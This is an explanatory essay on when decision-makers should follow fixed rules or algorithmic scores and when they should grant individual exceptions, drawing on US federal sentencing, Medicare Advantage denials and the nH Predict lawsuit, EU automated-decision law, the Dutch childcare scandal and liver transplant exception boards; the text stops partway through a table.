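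Schauer accepts the awkward consequence that a hospital can be right to forbid its surgeons to break the limit even when a particular surgeon would be right to break it. The hospital has to set one policy for all its surgeons, and it can't tell beforehand which of them will judge exceptions well. It might have to discipline a surgeon who did the best thing for her patient.

A compromise is to treat the rule as a strong presumption. The surgeon follows the limit without looking for exceptions, but departs from it if she comes across a reason so strong that it is obvious. A broken-leg fact would qualify, as would the 20% risk of leaving the patient untreated. A presumption still saves much of the time that a strict rule does, because the surgeon doesn't investigate every case. But it protects her less against pressure from relatives, who will insist that their own reason is obvious.

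### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards and distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

Rules cost more to make than standards because someone has to do the research before any case arises. Standards cost more to apply, because each decision-maker has to work out what was reasonable, and they usually cost more to obey. If 10,000 farmers must use pesticides "safely", each has to find out what a court would consider safe, or guess. A regulator could do the research once and publish a list. Some farmers won't find out what the law requires under either system, but more will read a list than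 pay for a legal opinion.

Let F be the extra cost of making the rule and n the number of cases. Let s and r be the costs per case of using the standard and the rule, and m the extra harm per case from the rule's mistakes. The rule is the cheaper choice when

F < n × (s − r − m)

Suppose a hospital spends $20,000 on research to add a provision for one rare condition to its protocol. Deciding a case from scratch costs $550, and applying the provision costs $50. If the provision makes no more mistakes than a doctor would, it pays for itself after 40 patients. If its mistakes do an extra $300 of harm per patient, it pays for itself after 100, and if they do $500 or more, it never does. A condition that appears once in five years is therefore best left to the doctor who sees it. This is an economic reason to leave rare facts to human judgment, even when a rule could cover them.

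Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A rule need not be crude, and a detailed one may cover more facts than a hurried judge considers. A statistical model is an extreme example, because its builders fix its content before the case arises and it may use hundreds of facts. Computers have made detailed rules much less expensive to apply, but no easier to obey, because people can't plan around a model's output if they can't predict it.

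### What it costs to find the exceptions

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year by algorithm, and the recommendation is wrong in 1,000 of them. A human review costs $50 and, for simplicity, always identifies these exceptions correctly. The agency can review every case, or ask everyone a screening question and review only the 5% whose answers suggest something unusual. Suppose that 5% includes 800 of the exceptions.

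| | Review everybody | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Total cost | $5,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Exceptions found | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cost per exception found | $5,000 | about $313 |
| Exceptions missed | 0 | 200 |

Screening misses 200 people, although it looks like very good value. Reviewing the other 95,000 cases to find them would cost the agency $4.75 million, or $23,750 for each person found. That is far too much to prevent a missed appointment reminder, but many people would think it worth spending to spare someone who should be free months in jail.

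The example leaves out the time it takes to ask the question and the mistakes reviewers make. If asking costs $1 per person, the cost of each exception found rises to about $438. If reviewers wrongly grant an exception in 1% of ordinary cases, reviewing everybody produces 990 wrong exceptions and screening produces 42. Full review therefore finds 200 more real exceptions than screening but also grants 948 more wrong ones.

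The 200 people are unlikely to be a random group. People who read poorly, speak another language or don't realise that a fact matters are more likely to give an answer that reveals nothing. When an agency saves money by screening with a questionnaire, these people may bear most of the harm. A review board for exceptions can't help them if their cases never reach it.

### Sentencing before and after the guidelines

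Over the last fifty years, American federal judges have sentenced defendants without guidelines, with binding ones and with advisory ones. Their sentences therefore give some evidence of what happens when rules become stricter or looser.

Until the 1980s, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. Judge Marvin Frankel called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in 1973. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) describes a 1974 study in which one judge would have sentenced a defendant to three years and another would have sentenced the same defendant to twenty. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. The guidelines took effect in 1987.

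The guidelines work much like a points-based algorithm. The judge gives the offence a level from 1 to 43, adding or subtracting for facts such as the use of a gun or a guilty plea, and puts the defendant in one of six categories of criminal history. A table converts the two into a range of months. For example, level 24 and category II give 57 to 71 months, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. The manual has become very detailed, and in 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) deleted 26 of its 298 adjustments for particular features of an offence because courts seldom used them. On Kaplow's account, a provision that hardly anyone uses is unlikely to be worth writing.

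At first the ranges were binding. A judge could tailor a sentence to the case by departing from the range, but only in limited circumstances, chiefly where the case had a feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. A judge who simply thought the range too harsh had to apply it.

Differences between judges shrank, though not dramatically. Yang reports that James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges in 25 cities where cases went to judges more or less at random. The expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, found that the share of all variation in sentences that came from the judge fell from 2.32% to 1.24%.

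Those percentages are shares of variance, which is calculated from squared differences, so a small share can still mean a difference of several months. If the standard deviation of sentences is 50 months, a judge one standard deviation harsher than the average judge adds about 7.6 months if the share is 2.32%, and about 5.6 months if it is 1.24%.

### After the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* explains that ranges depended partly on facts found by judges, under a lower standard of proof than juries use. The Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate and consider the range but may choose a different sentence. In *Gall* and *Kimbrough* (both 2007), the Court told appeal courts to defer to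 such choices and allowed judges to depart from the range over policy disagreements with the Commission.

Yang needed to know which judge had passed each sentence, but the Commission removes that information from its public data, so she matched its records with two other sources. She kept only the courthouses where cases appeared to be assigned to judges at random, which left about 270,000 defendants. The table shows the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, or harsher than about five-sixths of judges. The last column shows how much more often a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average sentenced below the range when prosecutors had not asked for it.

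| Period | Force of the guidelines | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Extra below-range sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 – Sept 2009 | Advisory, deferential appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

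Differences between judges doubled from the first period to the last, as Yang concludes, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, when Congress had made the guidelines stricter than ever. Where no mandatory minimum sentence applied, judges differed about as much at the end as they had just before the ruling. Differences in judges' use of below-range sentences (last column) followed the legal changes more closely. They were smallest under the strictest regime and largest under the loosest.

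If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, as Yang assumes, two judges picked at random would have differed by about three months in the first period and six in the last. The latter is more than the 4.9-month difference in 1986–87, but sentences had become much longer by the last period and the studies cover different courts, so the comparison does not show that sentencing had become less consistent than it was without guidelines.

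Prosecutors account for part of the pattern. They decide whether to bring a charge that carries a mandatory minimum sentence, which binds the judge whatever the guidelines recommend. In the published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), Yang finds that prosecutors seem to bring such charges selectively, depending on the judge. Limiting judges' discretion can therefore shift it to prosecutors, as happened with automatic death sentences. A prosecutor's choice of charge is also harder to examine than a sentence a judge must explain in court.

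More recent figures still show wide gaps between judges. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compares the median sentences of 873 judges, using data on 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. In Philadelphia, one judge's median was 64 months, while another gave no prison time to at least half of the defendants. In seven courthouses, the medians were identical. Comparing the highest and lowest medians exaggerates the usual difference, especially in a courthouse with many judges, and TRAC warns that differences between judges are not necessarily unjustified.

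### Racial gaps

The Commission reported in 2010 that the gap between Black and white men's sentences in otherwise similar cases had roughly quadrupled since the guidelines were at their strictest. In *Free at Last* (2015), Yang describes the evidence as mixed. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi found no sudden change around the *Booker* ruling. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach found a wider gap after the later rulings, but attributed it mainly to mandatory minimums. Yang estimated that the gap grew by almost two months after *Booker*.

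Whether judges' discretion widens racial gaps in sentencing depends partly on which defendants a researcher treats as alike. Many studies compare people with the same guideline range, and so ignore any unfairness in the range itself. Derrick Kimbrough, whose case reached the Supreme Court, had a range of 228 to 270 months for offences involving crack cocaine. If all the cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. More than four-fifths of crack defendants at the time were Black, so the longer ranges for crack added to a racial gap that these studies leave out. The judge thought the difference between crack and powder unjustified and gave Kimbrough 180 months, the legal minimum. More discretion could therefore narrow the gap that the ranges created, even if it widened the gap among people with the same range.

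Judges differ in how they use their discretion. Cohen and Yang (2016) found that judges appointed by Republican presidents gave Black defendants longer sentences, relative to similar defendants of other races, than judges appointed by Democratic presidents did. The difference was about half the overall racial gap, and it grew when judges had more discretion.

### The argument over judges' discretion

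People who want firmer guidelines argue that courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and that no defendant should serve an extra six months because of which judge he drew. Federal judges also hold office for life, so the public cannot vote them out. Differences between judges may grow with time, since Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked under the binding version. Judge William Sessions, a former chair of the Commission, has proposed making the guidelines binding again but with broader ranges, and having juries find the facts that raise a sentence.

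In *Booker Rules*, Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) argue for leaving the guidelines advisory. Baron-Evans worked for the federal public defenders, and Stith is a Yale law professor who took part in the earlier study of 25 cities. They argue that Congress wanted the Commission to learn from judges, who would explain why they had departed from a range so that the Commission could study their reasons and revise the guidelines. When binding rules and strict appeals suppressed reasoned departures, the Commission lost its best evidence of where the guidelines went wrong. Baron-Evans and Stith believe that both sentences and guidelines improved once judges could disagree openly.

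The same argument applies to any algorithm with human reviewers. A hospital that forbids overrides won't learn which patients its surgeons would have treated differently unless it records their objections. Since it can do that without letting surgeons override the algorithm, the argument supports recording disagreement more strongly than it supports discretion.

Defenders also argue that uniformity was never the law's only aim. *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, a paper on the federal defenders' website, points out that the 1984 Act required the Commission to avoid unwarranted disparities while keeping enough flexibility for individual sentences. Uniformity can mean giving the same sentence to people whose guilt differs. If drug weight largely determines the sentencing range, a courier paid a few hundred dollars may face much the same range as the shipment's owner.

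Most judges agree with the defenders. In a 2010 survey that Baron-Evans and Stith cite, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing. Another 14% preferred binding guidelines with broader ranges and jury fact-finding, 8% wanted no guidelines, and 3% wanted the old binding system back. Judges know the work, but their own power is in question, so the low support for having no guidelines is more telling than the majority's preference for advisory ones.

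### The 2025 amendments

After *Booker*, judges could still leave the range through a departure, for reasons listed in the manual, or through a variance, based on the broader purposes and factors in the 1984 Act. Judges came to prefer variances. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that the Commission therefore removed departures from the process, effective 1 November 2025. Judges now calculate the range and then consider the factors in the Act. The Commission expected no change in outcomes, according to the National Law Review.

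Early figures seem to show a large rise in the share of sentences that fall within the guideline range. The share was 51.5% in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, and 59.1% in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, according to preliminary data in its *Quarterly Data Report* (2026).

Much of that increase comes from a change in how the Commission counts. Some defendants, mostly in immigration cases, get a lower sentence for pleading guilty quickly. This reduction used to count as a departure below the range, but it now lowers the range itself, so many of the same sentences count as within it. Without those cases, the figure is 54.1%. The share was also rising before the amendment, from 41.9% in 2022. Immigration offences, where judges usually stay within the range, have also become a larger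 part of the caseload. Excluding immigration offences, the share rose only from 40.3% to 43.0%.

The share of sentences that fell below the range without a request from prosecutors barely changed, from 18.6% before to 17.9% after. Such sentences made up 48.7% of cases in the Eastern District of New York and 5.9% in the Western District of Texas, though the Texas court handles far more immigration cases. These figures compare districts, so they cannot show whether judges in the same courthouse now sentence more alike.

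## Legal duties to consider the individual case

A federal judge must consider the defendant as well as the sentencing guideline range. Other areas of law now place a similar duty on people who use an algorithm's advice, but the requirements differ. A law may require that a human take part in the decision, that whoever decides look at the individual facts, or that someone be free to depart from the recommendation. A decision can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has taken part in the decision but has not looked at the patient's circumstances, and an official who studies a file carefully may have no power to change the result.

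### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide its benefits under contract with the government. These insurers must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but can refuse to pay for care that is not medically necessary.

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), governs those refusals. eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* requires an insurer to base each decision on Medicare's coverage criteria, whether the care is reasonable and necessary, the patient's own history along with the physician's recommendations and clinical notes, and, where appropriate, the involvement of the insurer's medical director. A separate rule requires a physician or another suitable professional to review any denial on medical grounds.

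*Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), applies the regulation to algorithms. Insurers may use algorithms, but may not base coverage decisions on "a larger data set" in place of the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. For example, an insurer may predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not stop paying until it has reassessed her and found that she no longer meets the criteria. If the prediction was 17 days and she still needs daily skilled care on day 18, the insurer has to keep paying.

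The word "instead" is debatable, since a model that compares a patient's age and diagnosis with those of earlier patients also uses her own history. A practical test is whether a fact the model never received, such as a fall last night, can change the decision.

The duty does not require insurers to make exceptions to Medicare's criteria. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only for people who need skilled care daily. An insurer can therefore deny coverage to a patient who needs skilled care twice a week, even if she would be safer in the facility than at home.

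CMS has amended this part of the regulations several times since the memo, but the four grounds in the July 2026 text are the same as those the memo quotes. The latest major rule took effect before that text, on 1 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026). CMS (2025) announced that it would not finalise a proposal for separate AI guardrails. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Parduhn, 2026) reported another large set of changes in November, but these are still only proposed.

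### The nH Predict case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family did not think he was ready to stop and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action that began in Minnesota in November 2023.

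The case concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that the company let these predictions replace doctors' judgment.

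naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to internal documents. The health news site STAT reported the target in an investigation that Potter's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* (2023) quotes. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the predictions.

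A target for each patient would leave almost no room for tailoring, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. A target for the average would leave slightly more. Suppose an employee handles 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. Their combined stays may exceed the predicted 1,000 days by ten. If five patients need six extra days each, the other 45 must leave a combined 20 days early, whatever their condition.

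Such a target would be unreasonable even if the model were right on average. If patients' actual needs typically differ from the prediction by eight days, the average for 50 patients will fall within 1% of the prediction only about one time in seven. An employee who regularly meets the target is therefore probably adjusting stays to fit the predictions.

The plaintiffs also say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. They had not proved that figure when they filed the complaint. They say about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the report they cite for this covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.

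Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

The reversal rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate among all denials, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 denials and 100 are wrong. If 60 of the wrongly denied patients and 10 of the correctly denied patients appeal, and every appeal is decided correctly, the reversal rate is 86% although the error rate is 10%. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate, because some of the patients with the strongest claims may be too ill to appeal.

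In 2023, about 10% of all denials were overturned on appeal. Nobody tested the 88% that went unchallenged, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. Even the lower figure is right only if every reversal corrected a mistake, and some may have followed from new medical records. A random sample is more informative. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 13% of a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 3.2 million denials would include more than 400,000 wrong ones.

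The company denies that nH Predict is used to decide anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a tool for planning a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only the roughly 122 physicians who serve as medical directors can deny it. The company maintains that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

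A prediction could affect a patient's coverage even if no physician saw it. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. An earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to stop paying. More reviews also increase the risk of a mistake. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who needed care throughout three reviews would have a 27% chance of losing coverage. The plaintiffs allege that the company restarts the process by requesting new records as soon as a patient wins an appeal.

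A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show that nH Predict caused the rise, because naviHealth took over managing this care at the same time.

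The court may never decide whether the company gave patients the individual consideration that Medicare requires. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the contract claims continue because the company's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether humans made the decisions, and much less about how well they considered each patient.

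In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions and what savings the company expected. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and underlying data, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to test the predictions.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The parties also disagree about damages. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, and UnitedHealth asked in August to add a defence that bars courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

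### State insurance laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the decision more directly by barring an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool must also use the patient's individual information and may not rely solely on group data.

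The law lets insurers approve care automatically. This seems sensible, because patients seldom need a human to reconsider an approval, and automatic approvals give physicians more time to review requests that might be refused.

Other states use different wording. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona comes closest to protecting the freedom to disagree, because it requires a medical director to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal rules for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, require a denial to come from "an individual who has appropriate expertise", according to the eCFR.

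State laws leave out many of the people they might seem to protect. They generally cannot regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. They also do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and such employers cover well over half of Americans with insurance through work.

### Public bodies that follow a policy too strictly

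English law had a rule against mechanical decisions long before governments used algorithms. When Parliament gives a public body discretion, the body may adopt a policy for using it but may not refuse to consider exceptions. Lawyers call such a refusal "fettering discretion".

The leading case is *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1970). The government gave grants for industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The company still lost, because officials had listened to its arguments and were entitled to reject them.

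The same principle should apply to a council that uses a score to allocate housing. The council can follow the score in nearly every case, but it breaks the law if it tells staff never to depart from the score. The duty fits broken-leg facts well, since they are the kind of new information an applicant might raise. It is less useful to someone who does not realise that a fact matters, because officials do not generally have to search for reasons to make an exception. It gives no protection where Parliament has left officials no discretion, and it does not bind private insurers.

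### Risk scores in sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned whether a criminal court could use a risk score and still sentence the defendant as an individual. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to an individual sentence because they described people like him rather than Loomis himself, and that he could not challenge them because the method was a trade secret.

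The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn the judge that it is based on group data, that its method is secret and that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority defendants. To protect the defendant, the court relied mainly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score and to weigh facts it left out.

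The restriction is hard to enforce. The court let judges use a score when considering whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, which is very close to deciding whether to imprison them. The sentencing judge had cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, but later said the sentence would have been the same without it. A defendant can hardly disprove this, and a judge may sincerely believe it without knowing how much the score influenced the decision.

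### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must include suitable safeguards.

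Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this approach, human approval makes little difference if the outcome nearly always follows the score.

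In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation might show how different data would have changed the result. This helps someone identify a mistake or a missing fact, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make an exception because of that fact.

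European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had been involved in little more than a symbolic way.

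Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it properly, understand its limits and guard against relying on it too readily. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit scoring, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance.

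Article 14 provides a clearer power to override than most other laws, but it does not generally require a person to examine every case. An overseer who checks a sample of decisions and can stop the system might satisfy it. The duty also does not apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

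### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 to 2019 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the system did not show officials why an application had scored highly.

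A mistake could be ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and the authority interpreted the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share. A parent who received €10,000 and was €500 short on her share could therefore have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

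A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The algorithm was only part of the cause. It selected some of the people to investigate but did not set the penalty, and other families came under suspicion because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

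Human review did little for these parents, because the officials had no explanation of why the parents were suspected and believed they had no power to reduce the debt. Changes to the law in 2020 addressed the lack of power. A hardship clause now lets the authority depart from the rules when they produce a serious injustice, and it can reduce a disproportionate repayment. These provisions would help the parent who was €500 short only if an official learned about her situation and recognised it as a hardship.

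### When review becomes routine approval

The table compares what these laws require on paper.

| Source of the duty | Must a human take part? | Must someone consider the individual facts? | Is there freedom to decide otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for medical denials | Yes | Only within Medicare's criteria |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for medical denials | Yes | Yes, on medical necessity |
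| Rule against fettering | Not expressly | Yes, if someone raises them | Yes |
| *Loomis* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Often only on request | Yes, in a meaningful review | Yes, in a meaningful review |
| AI Act Article 14 | Yes, as an overseer | Not in every case | Yes |
| Dutch hardship clause | Not expressly | Yes, where hardship comes to light | Yes |

An organisation can meet the requirement for human involvement while giving the person no time to think. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna says the system speeds up payment for routine procedures that patients have already had.

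Job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. This does not prove that they approved results without thinking, since the program might have been right nearly every time. But if even 5% of the people had an unrecorded fact that should have changed their group, the clerks missed at least seven-eighths of them. Clerks reportedly lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if they disagreed with the program.

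In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system seem acceptable while taking the blame for its mistakes. In Michigan, 44% of the MIDAS fraud findings that a human had reviewed were still wrong, which supports his view.

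However, routine approval is not inevitable. The judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain. In experiments that included more than a thousand Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. But the participants judged invented cases, without a backlog or a manager tracking how often they departed from the advice.

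Staff working conditions may therefore matter more than the presence of a human. A care coordinator who is formally allowed to approve a longer stay has little freedom to do so if she might lose her job for it. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. Those records should be much better evidence than a written policy of whether staff could safely disagree with nH Predict.

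## Ways to grant exceptions consistently

Decision-makers who have a legal duty to consider individual cases still need a way to do so consistently. American liver transplantation offers unusually good evidence on this problem because a formula ranks the patients, hospitals file about 5,000 new exception requests a year, and a national registry records what happens to everyone on the list.

### Patients whom the liver score misjudges

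The United States ranks most liver patients aged 12 or over by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates how soon they will die without a transplant. Younger children have a similar score, PELD. The original MELD formula uses three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails to clear it, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys are failing. Scores run from 6 to 40. A patient with a bilirubin of 8, an INR of 2.2 and a creatinine of 2 scores 30, and one with values of 1.5, 1.2 and 1 scores 10. Newer versions also count sodium, albumin and the patient's sex.

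The formula works well for people whose livers are failing. But liver cancer can be severe without raising the score, as *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* explains. Someone who scores 10 may have a tumour that will soon grow too large for a transplant to cure. Other patients have repeated infections of the bile ducts, which can kill them even though their blood tests look fairly good between attacks. In both cases, the score understates the danger even though every entry is correct.

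### How a hospital asks for an exception

The hospital applies for a higher score on the patient's behalf. If the patient has a listed diagnosis, meets the written criteria and accepts the standard exception score, a computer approves the request. Any other request goes to the National Liver Review Board, whose volunteer experts review requests anonymously, according to UNOS, the non-profit that has long run the transplant network. The hospital has to explain in writing why the patient is in more danger than the score suggests.

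Prentice (2017), in *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*, describes a procedure with separate boards for adult liver cancer, other adult conditions and children. Five randomly chosen members of the relevant board vote, and four must approve. After a refusal, the hospital can appeal to the same five, then to a team of nine that meets by telephone, and finally to a national committee. An exception lapses after 90 days unless the hospital renews it.

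Most adults with an exception get a score three points below the median for recent transplant recipients in their area, because a fixed score would give patients different priority in different areas. In 2015 the median was 23 in one region and 35 in another, so a score of 28 would have put a patient near the front of the list in the first region and well back in the second.

Granting an exception doesn't increase the supply of livers, so it moves other patients down the waiting list. Suppose the local median score is 30 and a cancer patient, E, gets an exception score of 27.

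| Patient | Score from blood tests | Place before the exception | Place after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 29 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 26 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 3 |

If three suitable livers arrive before anything else changes, E gets the third and C does not get one. A programme in Atlantic Canada used to give cancer patients 22 points when they joined the list, then switched to a score three points below the median at transplant. According to *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, deaths fell among patients without cancer after the switch. The comparison covers only one centre before and after the change, but it shows that the generosity of exceptions can affect people who never applied for one.

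### From eleven boards to one

Until May 2019, eleven regional boards made these decisions, mostly with their own local criteria. Gish, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, examined 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008, mostly for conditions without national criteria. Boards approved between 54.7% and 100% of first requests. Outside the region that refused nobody, boards turned down between 24% and 80% of requests based on stubborn fluid build-up, and between 8% and 75% of those based on bleeding.

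Patients with the same diagnosis can differ in how ill they are. Chance also explains some of that last range, since only 232 patients applied mainly because of bleeding, but it is unlikely to explain most of the variation. The decisions also mattered: 82.4% of patients who got their exception went on to have a transplant, compared with 65.7% of those who did not, so their odds were 2.45 times as high.

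The table compares the regional boards' last two years with two years of the national board, using figures from Foutz (2022), *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*.

| | May 2017 – May 2019 | Feb 2020 – Feb 2022 |
|---|---|---|
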